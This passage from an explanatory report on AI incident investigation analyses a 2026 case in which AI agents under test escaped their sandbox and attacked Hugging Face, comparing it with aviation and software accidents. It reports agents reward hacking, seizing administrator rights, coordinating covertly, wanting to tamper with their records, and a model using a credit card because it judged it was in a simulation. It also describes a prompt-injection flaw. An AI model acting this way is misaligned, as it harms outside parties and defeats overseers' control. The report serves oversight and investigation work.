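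### Immediate causes, contributing factors and root causes

The immediate cause of an incident is the last event that produced the harm. In the incident of 11 July 2026, that event was agents running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Contributing factors helped bring it about. A root cause is an underlying condition that, if corrected, would prevent this incident and others of the same kind.

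Investigators often look for causes by asking whether the incident would have happened without a given condition. This rarely leaves them with one root cause. If an attack needed an impossible task, a persistent model and a route to the internet, removing any one of them would have prevented it, so all three count equally as causes. The test can also miss a condition that mattered. If agents have two routes to the internet, closing either one leaves the other open, so neither route counts as a cause by itself.

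OpenAI ran into this problem in July. It fixed a real cause by blocking the paths that agents had used to take over the package store. But the day after testing resumed, agents exploited a different flaw to reach the internet through the rebuilt store.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* uses the term "root cause seduction" for expecting an accident to have a single cause. Investigators who expect this tend to settle on an operator's mistake or a technical fault. The organisation fixes that and later has the same accident, because nobody has changed the management decisions behind it.

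OpenAI attributed the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time and messages between agents. The combination was probably not rare, since the impossible tasks were part of the benchmark, OpenAI had trained the main model to persist, and agents had been leaving one another messages since May. The three conditions also describe only the tasks and the models, not any decisions by staff.

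### Two ways to organise the causes

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed the CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) method. Investigators first state the hazard and the safety rule that should have prevented it. They then work outwards from the physical event to the people directly in control, their managers, suppliers and regulators. They record each party's safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the context of those actions and any mistaken beliefs behind them.

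The course's main example is Comair flight 5191, which crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 after its pilots took off from the wrong runway, which was too short for their aircraft. The pilots had also broken a rule by talking for 40 seconds about matters unrelated to the flight. Investigators looking for a single cause could have stopped there.

The CAST analysis, by a Comair pilot, went further. Construction had changed the taxi route, so the pilots' airport chart was wrong. The airline had received a notice about local changes by fax but left it out of the flight's paperwork. One controller was doing two jobs because the guidance to staff them separately had only been given verbally. The airport believed that complying with federal guidelines made it safe enough, and it had passed its last three inspections.

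Recording what people mistakenly believed helps investigators avoid hindsight bias. Listing what somebody should have done doesn't explain why they did something else. MIT OpenCourseWare advises investigators to assume that people acted reasonably and to ask why each decision made sense at the time.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts this kind of thinking to AI agents. It sorts causes into three classes and lists the evidence needed to investigate each one. The July examples in this table are not from the paper.

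| Class | What it includes | Examples from July | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, the software around the model | Training that rewarded agents for exploiting their environment | Training records, logs of changes between versions |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | Impossible tasks, a package store with security flaws, messages from other agents | Prompts, tool outputs, details of each tool |
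| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | A false belief that the scorer would check transcripts | Chains of thought, actions |

"Cognitive" here refers to visible errors in what an agent does and does not imply that it thinks like a person. The classes can overlap. A badly specified reward, for example, may belong to both the system and the task, and investigators should use whichever class helps them find a remedy.

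Ezell and colleagues applied the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Public information did not show whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a request from its user or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Without access to the model's reasoning and the design of its filters, outsiders could not judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

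The framework by Ezell and colleagues has two gaps that matter for the July incident. Its list of problems with tasks covers vague instructions, conflicting instructions and limits on time or money, but not impossible tasks. It also has no class for management decisions. The aviation system it draws on includes organisational influences and unsafe supervision, but the framework's own list starts with how developers build the model. Ezell and colleagues say the list is not exhaustive, so an investigator could add impossible tasks and management decisions. An investigator should use both this framework and CAST, because CAST covers management better and the framework is more specific about what can go wrong in the model and its tools.

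### The Hugging Face incident, layer by layer

The hazard in July was that agents under test could reach outside systems, and OpenAI's controls should have prevented this. A CAST analysis based on the company's own account would look roughly like this:

| Part of the system | Safety responsibility | Unsafe action | Known context and beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Work on the task inside the sandbox | Attacked the package store, then Hugging Face | Many had impossible tasks and thought the scorer would read their transcripts |
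| Training | Reward work done as intended | Sometimes rewarded agents for getting round a restriction | Faulty tasks are hard to eliminate from very large training runs |
| Package store | Supply software without connecting agents to one another or to the internet | Made both connections possible | OpenAI had designed many workloads to share one credential |
| On-call staff | Stop a run that endangers other systems | Advised on 27 June that the run need not stop | OpenAI has not explained the decision |
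| Leaders of incident response | Make sure repairs address the whole problem | Repaired the store without dealing with the message board | They did not know about the board or why it mattered |

**The tasks.** The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. With 898 tasks in all, a task from that group was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

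(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47

This is strong evidence that unsolvable tasks contributed, but it doesn't isolate their effect. An agent that cannot finish its task may work longer, and agents that reasoned longer were also more likely to join the board. Investigators could separate the two effects by comparing agents that did the same amount of reasoning on solvable and unsolvable tasks.

The number of impossible tasks is also unclear. If the benchmark's estimate for target programs, 30 to 40%, also holds for tasks, at least 269 were impossible, 71 more than the 198 that were never solved. Either the estimate is too high or some models got credit for answers they reached in unintended ways.

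**Training.** OpenAI used its models' chains of thought to search past training runs for similar behaviour. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the page had no setting for this. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, changed the time and also received a reward.

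This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main research model. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as frequent, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this began as a side effect of training agents to work together through an official tool.

These trends fit the theory that training taught the model to look for ways round its restrictions. They don't prove it, because the model was also becoming more capable, and a more capable agent will find more openings even if it is no more inclined to look for them. OpenAI's examples show that training rewarded the behaviour, so training is a plausible cause, but they don't show how much less the model would have probed without those rewards.

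**Infrastructure.** The package store let agents install software without contacting public websites directly, a sensible precaution against a different danger. But so many workloads used it that a weakness in the store affected all of them.

**Missed warnings.** The earliest known sign came on 20 April, when an agent wrote a file of its own to the store. An internal team noticed the message board in late May, but OpenAI does not explain in its report what the team did with that information.

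The decision of 27 June looks careless now, but the agents were taking a hacking test, so on-call staff may have thought that hacking was a sign the test was working. Only interviews could confirm this guess. If it is right, OpenAI would need to tell staff in advance which kinds of hacking are outside the test, rather than retrain them.

OpenAI says the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Its earlier monitoring focused more on staff using models to write code than on research workloads. But the June alert came two weeks before the break-in and did not stop the work, so earlier detection would not have been enough.

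A more promising change now requires staff who receive a serious alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so a rule like this would have required a pause. OpenAI could still have restarted the tests later, as it did on 7 July. To prevent the attack, someone would also have had to tell the leaders repairing the store that agents were using it to communicate.

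### Anthropic's search for a training cause

To find the source of Claude Mythos 5's biased reasoning, Anthropic started by comparing models. It wrote 12 scenarios that tended to produce such reasoning and ran each one five times per model. An AI grader scored the results from 1 (best) to 10.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Models from Claude Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.8 | About 4.5 to 5.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 2.4 |
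| Claude Mythos 5 | About 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 1.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | About 1.6 |

Newer models mostly did better on the test, but Mythos 5 did worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview. It still scored slightly better than Opus 4.7, even though Opus 4.7's conduct worried Anthropic less, so the test may have missed part of what made Mythos 5 unusual.

Anthropic next searched its reinforcement learning records and found only milder cases. An AI classifier flagged 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. If training had been rewarding biased reasoning overall, the share should have grown. In the most common type, the model decided that it could ignore a rule because the tests would not check for compliance.

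The behavior most similar to the PyPI incident was rarer. In about 0.025% of episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. Most of these episodes involved websites or computer programs where a fault had blocked the intended solution. In one case, the model used a colleague's credit card without clear permission and noted, correctly, that it was in a sandbox anyway. Anthropic suggests that so much training in simulations may lead models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

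Anthropic found no single root cause because the pattern in training did not match the models' later behaviour. On the website and computer tasks, Mythos 5 used the simulation excuse less often as training went on. Late in training, Opus 5 used it more often than Mythos 5 did, but scored much better on the test of biased reasoning.

These results do not rule out a training cause. The average can fall even while the behaviour increases on a few tasks, and a model may already have the bias when reinforcement learning begins. The classifier was also limited to reasoning that the model had written down.

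One finding concerned how Anthropic staff chose between two versions of Mythos 5. Anthropic had made training environments (tasks with their own surroundings and scoring) to teach models to respect limits. In some, a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible, and the model earned a reward only if it accepted failure. Anthropic trained one version with early forms of these environments and the other without them. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic chose the second version because employees found it much more usable.

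Anthropic now believes that leaving the environments out was a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's misalignment. Under CAST, an investigator would also record why the choice seemed reasonable. Staff had weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy and little evidence that they helped. But they based the decision on usability when the safety evidence was unclear, and the same thing could happen with another model.

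A later experiment supports Anthropic's revised view. Staff took a copy of the model from midway through reinforcement learning, with an average bias score of about 5.2, and trained it with more alignment environments. Its score fell to about 2.8. The released Mythos 5, trained from the same copy without the extra environments, improved nearly half as much, to about 4.1. The experiment is good evidence that alignment training reduces biased reasoning, but it doesn't show where the bias came from, because the starting copy already had it.

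### Testing a causal claim about training

Investigators who suspect a training cause can search the training records, compare checkpoints or retrain the model. The costs below are rough illustrations and assume $2 per million tokens read, $20 per test run and $10 million to repeat half of a reinforcement learning run.

| Test | What it can settle | What it leaves open | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
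| Search the training records | Whether the model met similar situations and was rewarded | Whether the reward changed its later behaviour | $16,000 for 400,000 episodes of 20,000 tokens |
| Compare checkpoints | When the behaviour appeared and whether it grew | Which part of the training changed it | $12,000 for 10 checkpoints, with 60 runs each |
| Retrain with and without the suspect environments | Whether those environments changed the behaviour of this model | Whether they would affect another model in the same way | $60 million for three copies of each version |

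A search has to be large when the behaviour is rare. At a rate of 0.025%, investigators would have to read about 400,000 episodes to expect 100 examples. At the same rate, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless episodes would produce about 40 false alarms for every real case, so people or a second model would have to check the flagged episodes.

Comparing checkpoints can rule out some explanations with little effort. If the behaviour was already common before a suspect environment was added to training, that environment did not start it. A behaviour that appeared afterwards could still have another cause, because thousands of other tasks may have been added at about the same time.

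Retraining is the only one of these tests that changes the suspected cause and measures the effect. Investigators need to train several copies with the suspect environments and several without them, because training the same model twice can give different results. If the environments made no difference, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance, with three copies of each version, that all three trained with them would score worse than all three trained without them. With one copy of each, that chance would be 1 in 2.

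Testing combinations of changes is even more expensive. In 2025, an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. As Ezell and colleagues point out, OpenAI wrote that changes which had looked beneficial separately may have caused the problem together. Testing every combination of five suspect changes would take 32 versions and cost $320 million at the price above, even with only one copy of each version.

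A cheaper approach is to add the suspect training to an existing model. Anthropic had trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on environments that encouraged reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended). It tested this variant in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, with deliberately easy exploits. The variant attacked the simulated site in 38% of runs, while ordinary Opus 4.8 and seven other Claude models never did. This shows that rewarding cheating can lead a model to attempt such an attack. Investigators would have to run tests on OpenAI's research model or a close relative to find out whether it did so there, but OpenAI has stopped all training of both.

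Given these costs, investigators should search the records and compare checkpoints after any serious incident, but retrain a model only if the answer would change how the developer trains its next one.

### When incidents share an outside contractor

Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises from its contractor, Irregular, had kept the models off the internet as intended. No change to a single model could have prevented all four incidents, since they involved four different models.

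The fault also persisted. In January, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got out by the same route that the internal research model used in a different exercise. If anyone had investigated the January run at the time, they might have closed the route before the other incidents. But an investigator who looked no further than the connection would have missed the models' recklessness, much as Anthropic did in July.

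A contractor can introduce the same fault at several developers. If Irregular supplied these exercises to other companies, those companies' models may have had the same open connection. Each company would see only its own transcripts and could reasonably conclude that it had made an isolated mistake in setting up a test.

An inquiry into only one developer could still find signs of a shared cause. While attacking a real company, Claude Opus 4.7 found user accounts with names like "ctf@example.com", apparently created by earlier intruders in a capture-the-flag exercise. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents created the accounts. Those agents may have been from Anthropic's own runs, since four runs attacked the same company, or they may have been running another developer's model.

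Investigators can check by searching the developer's transcripts for the action that created each account. If no transcript contains it, they should ask the affected company for its login records and ask the contractor three questions:

- Which other customers ran the same exercise, and in which version?
- Who was responsible for blocking internet access in each case, and who checked?
- Has any other customer reported unexpected traffic or a complaint from an outside organisation?

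The contractor has an interest in the outcome, and it may be unable to answer if its contracts keep customers' identities confidential. Developers could partly solve this in advance by requiring contractors to warn every customer when any customer finds a fault. Outside investigators who work with several developers are also well placed to notice a common cause, provided their agreements let them compare their findings. Some developers have discussed barring evaluators from working at two companies at once, which would remove that advantage.

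Software suppliers already handle shared faults this way. On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw that agents had used to take over its package store, so that JFrog could repair the product for its other customers. There is no equally well-established way to report faulty AI tests. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that no dedicated, secure system existed for reporting AI incidents in detail, which made it hard for organisations to share sensitive evidence such as chains of thought. A warning about a test environment could leave out most of that evidence, because other customers would only need to know which version was affected and how to check whether its internet connection was open.

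## How software incidents differ from physical accidents

Investigators of a plane crash usually have wreckage to examine. For the attack on Hugging Face, Wijk and colleagues had digital records and interviews with OpenAI's staff. Software failures can be easier to investigate than crashes because engineers can run the program again. This was true of one famous rocket failure but only partly true of a radiation machine and a self-driving car, and it is less true of AI agents.

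### What survives

Wreckage is unique, so nobody can repeat a test that destroys a part, such as cutting open a turbine blade. It is also hard to forge, because metal bends, burns and tears according to physical laws, and a forger would have to get the marks right on every part that touched the forged one.

The same laws let investigators reason backwards from the damage. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes the first case, in Marietta, Georgia. The machine's printout feature was off, so the clinic had no paper record of the treatment. But the patient had a burn near her collarbone and a matching red patch on her back, as though the burn had gone through her. The clinic's physicist estimated she had received one or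 two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. He did not believe less than 8,000 rads could have caused the injury.

In a later overdose, the machine's display indicated that it had delivered only 6 of the 202 units the operator requested. The software did not warn operators when the radiation exceeded what its sensors could measure. The patient's injuries were better evidence of the dose than the display.

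Anyone can copy a digital record perfectly, so two teams can study the same transcript without damaging it. But a thief can also copy a record and leave the original in place, so the victim cannot work out what was stolen by looking for what is missing. Somebody with enough access can also alter a record without leaving a trace, unless another copy or a hash exists elsewhere. Some records never exist. During the same overdose, the video monitor in the treatment room was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

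Physical evidence can also disappear. A patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn after treatment on a Therac-25. Slots in the trays used to block part of the beam could have caused the pattern, but the trays had been thrown away by the time staff decided the burn was abnormal.

### The replay argument

The case for settling software incidents by replay is simple. If a program gets the same inputs in the same conditions, it should do the same thing again. Investigators can therefore reproduce the incident, then change one condition at a time to see which changes prevent it. The argument has five premises:

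1. The record includes everything that affected the system.
2. Somebody kept the system as it was.
3. The same inputs produce the same behaviour.
4. Investigators can restore or simulate the surroundings.
5. The system behaves in the test as it did in the incident.

### Ariane 5: a failure that engineers could reproduce

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. The European Space Agency's *Ariane 501* (1996) records that the heads of the agency and the French space agency, CNES, immediately set up an independent inquiry board. The board started work on 13 June and finished its report 36 days later.

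The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to two identical units that measured the rocket's movement, one active and one on standby. Both ran software reused from Ariane 4, including an alignment routine that had no use on Ariane 5 but kept running after lift-off. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. A value related to that speed became too large for the software to convert to the required format, so the standby unit shut down. The active unit failed in the same way about 0.05 seconds later and began sending diagnostic data. The main computer treated the diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

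Data sent to the ground were not enough to establish this. The rocket could transmit failure details only from whichever unit failed first, so details of the active unit's failure existed only in its memory. Searchers found both units in debris spread across about 12 square kilometres, nearly all of it mangrove swamp or savanna. Engineers read out the memory, checked the code and simulated the units' software with data from the flight. The simulation reproduced the failure, and the board considered the technical cause "established beyond reasonable doubt".

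All five premises held well enough. Engineers could reproduce the relevant surroundings by feeding measurements of motion into the software, which worked the same way in a laboratory. Replay also made the finding less dependent on trust in the board. The agencies behind the rocket had appointed the board, and some of its members worked for aerospace companies, but any engineer with the code and the flight data could repeat the simulation.

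The replay did not show why the fault existed. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload. The board found no direct justification for that choice in the source code and needed documents and statements from project staff to establish that several partners had agreed to it. This limit on replay is common. As Leveson and Turner point out, most computer-related accidents have come from errors in the software's requirements rather than in its code, and in those cases a perfect replay shows the software following its specification.

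### Therac-25: a fault that engineers could not reproduce

The Therac-25's manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could not reproduce the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, but suspected a faulty switch that sensed a turntable's position. Its engineers wired in the error they assumed had occurred, found some real weaknesses and fixed them. AECL then told hospitals that the machine was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times, although it admitted in its final report to the US regulator that it could not be sure of the cause.

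Four of the six overdoses came after that assurance, which also delayed the discovery of one of them. According to Leveson and Turner, the physicist at Yakima later wrote that because AECL had installed extra safety devices and claimed such a large improvement, staff had not believed their patient was overdosed.

At a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, a patient received a fatal overdose on 21 March 1986, and the machine displayed the message "Malfunction 54". AECL's engineers ran tests for a day but did not reproduce the message. One reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. The centre put the machine back into service on 7 April, and four days later it gave a second patient a fatal overdose.

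The centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. Before both accidents she had entered the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to the code for electrons. After much effort, they found the fault depended on how fast she edited. The software could finish reading the prescription before she had finished correcting it, leaving some parts of the machine set for X-rays and others for electrons. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to trigger the fault at will. AECL could not reproduce it until he explained that speed mattered.

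Nobody had recorded the time between keystrokes, so engineers who entered the right commands too slowly saw the machine work normally. Failing to reproduce an incident is therefore weak evidence that it cannot happen. A good safety record can mislead in the same way. The centre had treated more than 500 patients on the machine before the first accident, but the operator had become faster with practice, so many of those treatments may have involved slower typing.

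After AECL and Hager reproduced the fault, they still could not establish how much radiation each victim had received. Hager first measured about 804 rads, but then realised that his instrument was saturated. AECL later measured 25,000 rads. Clinics that simulated the fault got very different doses because the software set a different starting pulse rate on each machine.

The same programming error existed in the older Therac-20, but it only blew fuses because separate circuits prevented the beam from turning on. A physicist at the University of Chicago took two months to find the error, after noticing that fuses blew most often when new students were using the machine. Running the software without the hardware would not have shown which machine was dangerous.

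Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, so information about how AECL developed and managed the software remains incomplete. Much of the information about the fault itself comes from one hospital physicist who kept investigating after the manufacturer had ruled out an overdose.

### The Uber crash: a detailed log of what the software detected

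On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, shows how the software classified her and where it predicted she would go:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
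| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it never predicted that she would keep crossing. Uber had also designed the system to delay emergency braking by one second because the company was worried about false alarms.

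Investigators can rely on this log to explain why the car kept going more than they could rely on a chain of thought to explain why an agent acted. The software used the label "bicycle" to predict the path, so the log records a step in the calculation that controlled the car. An agent's written reasoning may not record the steps that led to its action. The data came from Uber, however, including a playback of the sensor readings that investigators used to build the timeline. They could check the data on the impact against the damaged car and bicycle, but they had no physical evidence for checking the labels.

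Even so, investigators could not explain the whole accident from the log. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking Volvo had built into the car. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each test car to one, according to Fortune (2019). Investigators could not have learned why Uber made these decisions by replaying the sensor data.

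Uber later made a replay claim of its own. It told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognised the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Part of this is easy to check. At 45 miles per hour, or about 20.1 metres per second, the car would have covered about 80 metres in four seconds. The braking needed to stop within that distance is:

speed² ÷ (2 × distance) = 20.1² ÷ (2 × 80) ≈ 2.5 metres per second squared

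The original system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, so a car that began braking at that point could have stopped in time. Without running the new software on the recorded data, an outsider would find it harder to judge whether it would have recognised the pedestrian. Uber had also revised the software after learning about this crash, so success on this case would be weak evidence of how it would handle other pedestrians.

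Engineers can use a recording from a car's sensors to test new driving software only until the software makes a different choice from the one recorded. If it brakes where the original software did not, the sensors would pick up a different scene, so engineers have to simulate the rest. Investigators have the same problem when they restart an AI agent from a transcript and it issues a command that differs from the original.

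### Which premises fail for AI agents

| Premise | Ordinary software | Agents in the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| The record is complete | Sometimes: true enough for Ariane 5, false for the Therac-25 | No: some activity is missing, times are estimates and some tool outputs are false |
| Somebody kept the system | Usually, if the company archives old versions | Partly: the main model exists but is locked away, and OpenAI has rebuilt much of the infrastructure |
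| The same inputs produce the same behaviour | Usually, if the timing is also the same | Not exactly, though investigators can estimate how often a behaviour occurs |
| Investigators can restore the surroundings | Often, if the inputs are a limited set of measurements | No: they included live websites and about 1,200 agents |
| The system behaves the same in a test | Yes, unless somebody programmed it to detect tests | Uncertain, because models sometimes recognise a test |

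Better preparation could largely fix the first two problems. The surroundings are harder to restore, because on the message board each agent's output became another agent's input. Wijk and colleagues examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received assignments that traced back to a single coordinator. Changing one run could therefore have altered many others.

A single discovery also changed the course of the attack. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part before one confirmed that it could read files from a Hugging Face server, and the share then rose to over 90%. An investigator whose replay missed that discovery could wrongly conclude that the original conditions were safe. AECL's engineers made a similar mistake after a day of testing in which they typed too slowly to trigger the fault.

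Replay is still useful for investigating agents, but investigators can learn less from it than they could for Ariane 5. It can show how a model tends to act, but not whether events happened as the transcripts record them.

### What is new with AI agents

**The system writes part of the evidence.** Ariane 5's units stored details of their own failure, but engineers had specified what they would store. An AI agent composes its reasoning as it works, and training can make that reasoning less informative. Ezell and colleagues cite research finding that penalising models for reasoning about cheating can lead them to hide the behaviour. A developer trying to make its model behave better could therefore damage the evidence for a future investigation.

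**The system may have a reason to alter the evidence.** At least 20% of the agents in the July transcripts expressed a clear interest in tampering with their own records, and earlier estimates with looser criteria put the share at around 50%. Where they gave a reason, it was always to fool the automated scorer, never people. Investigators already have to allow for self-interest in the people and companies they question. AECL's staff, for example, told Hager that they knew of no overdoses on the Therac-25, though the company had investigated the Hamilton case months earlier. When an incident involves an AI agent, investigators have to be equally wary of the agent itself.

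**Many copies act at once.** Ariane 5 carried a second unit in case the first had a random hardware fault. Two mechanical parts rarely wear out at the same moment, but both units had the same design error and failed almost together. Copies of an AI model can also share mistakes. Agents across the message board held the same false belief about the scorer, and they often understood one another's messages with very little context, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models. Agreement among many agents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent witnesses.

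Differences between copies can be more informative. At least one agent called the attack malicious and decided to stay out of it, so the situation did not force every agent to join.

**Investigators can question the system afterwards.** Nobody could ask Ariane 5's software why it shut down, but an AI model can answer questions. The operator in Tyler remembered details that nobody had recorded, whereas a fresh copy of a model knows only what investigators tell it about the run, so it cannot fill gaps in the transcript from memory. However, investigators can restart the model before each question so that it doesn't adjust its answers to fit earlier ones, as a human witness might.

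### How firmly investigators can establish each finding

These ratings are judgements. They assume that air accident investigators have recovered the flight recorders and most of the wreckage, and that AI incident investigators have transcripts and some access to the model.

| Finding | AI agent incident | Typical air accident |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Firm where the victim's logs match the transcripts, weaker where a transcript is the only record | Firm, because recorders, radar and wreckage can confirm one another |
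| Sequence | Fairly firm, though exact times may be estimates | Firm, often to within a second |
| Authorisation | Mixed, because the instructions survive but may not set clear limits | Firm, because clearances and procedures are on record |
| Extent of harm | Fairly firm for damaged systems, weak for copied data | Firm for deaths, injuries and damage |
| Motive | Weak from the record alone, better with experiments on the original model | Often irrelevant to a mechanical failure, and weak if the crew died |
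| Cause in training | Weak without expensive retraining | Fairly firm, because investigators can check the crew's training records |
| Chance of recurrence | Fair for the conditions tested, weak for others | Fair, because similar aircraft provide inspections and flight histories |

Investigators usually have an agent's exact instructions, but it can still be surprisingly hard to establish what the agent was authorised to do, because the instructions may not state its limits. Nobody doubted which runway the Comair pilots in Kentucky were supposed to use, but Anthropic's models had no list of permitted targets. A developer can make findings about authorisation much firmer by writing the limits into the task before an incident occurs.

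The extent of harm is hard to establish for a different reason. Hugging Face can work out from its logs which files agents downloaded, but not who holds copies now. Physical harm can also be hard to measure, but in the Therac-25 accidents the uncertainty was about the dose, not about who had been hurt.

Motive is the only finding on which AI investigators could eventually do better than aviation investigators. They can rerun a model with one detail of the situation changed, which is impossible with a pilot who died in a crash. Anthropic ran similar tests on its models, and the results overturned its first explanation. Such tests require access to the original model.

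People can easily misjudge the chance that a software failure will recur if they treat software like a part that wears out. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL correctly assumed that programs do not degrade with use, but it left out programming errors that testing had missed. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and gave no justification. The risk from a design error depends on how often the conditions that trigger it arise. Ariane 4 had flown with the same weakness as Ariane 5 and never triggered it, but Ariane 5's fault would have recurred on any flight with the same software and a similar path.

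An AI agent's behaviour also depends on chance, so investigators who publish a figure for the risk should state the conditions they tested.

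## Legal powers, reporting duties and protection from blame

No law required OpenAI to let METR into its offices in July 2026 or show it any transcripts. When an airliner crashes in the United States, federal investigators can take its flight recorders, question its crew and ask a court to enforce their demands. Lawmakers who want to give AI incident investigators similar powers can borrow from aviation and learn from a short-lived board for software. AI incident laws passed so far mostly require developers to report incidents, and few require anyone to explain them.

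### How the National Transportation Safety Board gets evidence

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents in other kinds of transport. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, it can subpoena witnesses and evidence from anywhere in the country. If a company disobeys a subpoena, the board can sue in federal court, which can treat further refusal as contempt.

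The board's staff can enter an accident site and inspect any related records, including electronic ones. Under the U.S. Code, only the board decides which tests to run, who runs them and who watches. In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI made most of these decisions.

Since 2024 the board has also been able to demand design specifications and performance data from manufacturers and their suppliers, so it can run its own simulations of an accident. For an AI incident, the closest equivalent would be the power to demand the model's weights and the software around it. The NTSB could not use its powers on OpenAI, because they cover only transport.

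Airlines have duties before any investigator arrives. The federal regulations in eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* require an operator to notify the board immediately after an accident or certain serious incidents. The operator must also preserve the wreckage as far as possible and keep all its records, including internal memos about the event, until the board releases them. Ordinary violations of the board's rules on preserving aircraft carry a fine of at most $1,000 a day, but under the U.S. Code anyone who knowingly hides part of a crashed aircraft can go to prison for up to 10 years.

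The list of serious incidents includes near misses. An airline must report a take-off from the wrong runway at a public airport even if nobody is hurt. A similar list for AI developers could include any case where an agent reaches the internet from a sandbox without permission. OpenAI would then have had to report what its staff noticed in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

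The board has some protection from the rest of the government. It sends its budget request to Congress and the President at the same time, and no other agency can insist on approving its testimony first. In return, it can recommend changes but not order them. The Secretary of Transportation must answer a recommendation within 90 days and may refuse it, but must give reasons, which the board publishes.

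### Companies help with the facts but not the conclusions

The NTSB has about 400 employees to investigate roughly 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, according to NTSB's *The Party System*. It copes by making other organisations "parties" to an investigation, such as the airline or the engine's manufacturer. In aviation cases, only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, has a legal right to take part. The board chooses the other parties for their technical knowledge and can remove them.

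Each company's representatives sign NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which sets strict terms:

- They may not withhold anything relevant from the board.
- Lawyers, insurers and people pursuing a lawsuit cannot take part.
- They need permission to share findings with colleagues outside the investigation.
- They may not comment publicly on the cause until the board adopts its final report.

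An aircraft manufacturer that cooperates with an investigation learns of a dangerous fault early enough to fix it in other aircraft. An AI developer would have the same reason to cooperate, and so would a contractor whose faulty test might be running at several companies.

Parties to an NTSB investigation help collect facts and check the factual reports for errors, but NTSB staff write the analysis without them. A company can submit its own view of the cause, which the board puts in a public file. In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI's private comments led METR to change its report's emphasis and tone, which raised a doubt that the NTSB's rules would have removed. Under those rules, OpenAI could still have corrected mistakes about its systems, but its arguments about what the facts meant would have been public.

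One weakness of this arrangement is that the people who know most about an aircraft often work for its manufacturer, so they can influence which facts an investigator thinks to collect. Victims have no representative in the investigation to counter that influence. Daily Journal's *The Role of the NTSB in Aircraft Accident Litigation* explains that courts have upheld the exclusion of families' lawyers, despite complaints that dismantling an engine can spoil evidence a family needs. That complaint is weaker for AI incidents because investigators can copy a transcript without damaging it. They could give victims a copy of the relevant parts, though the victims' experts would need supervised access to test the model.

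### Keeping the investigation separate from punishment

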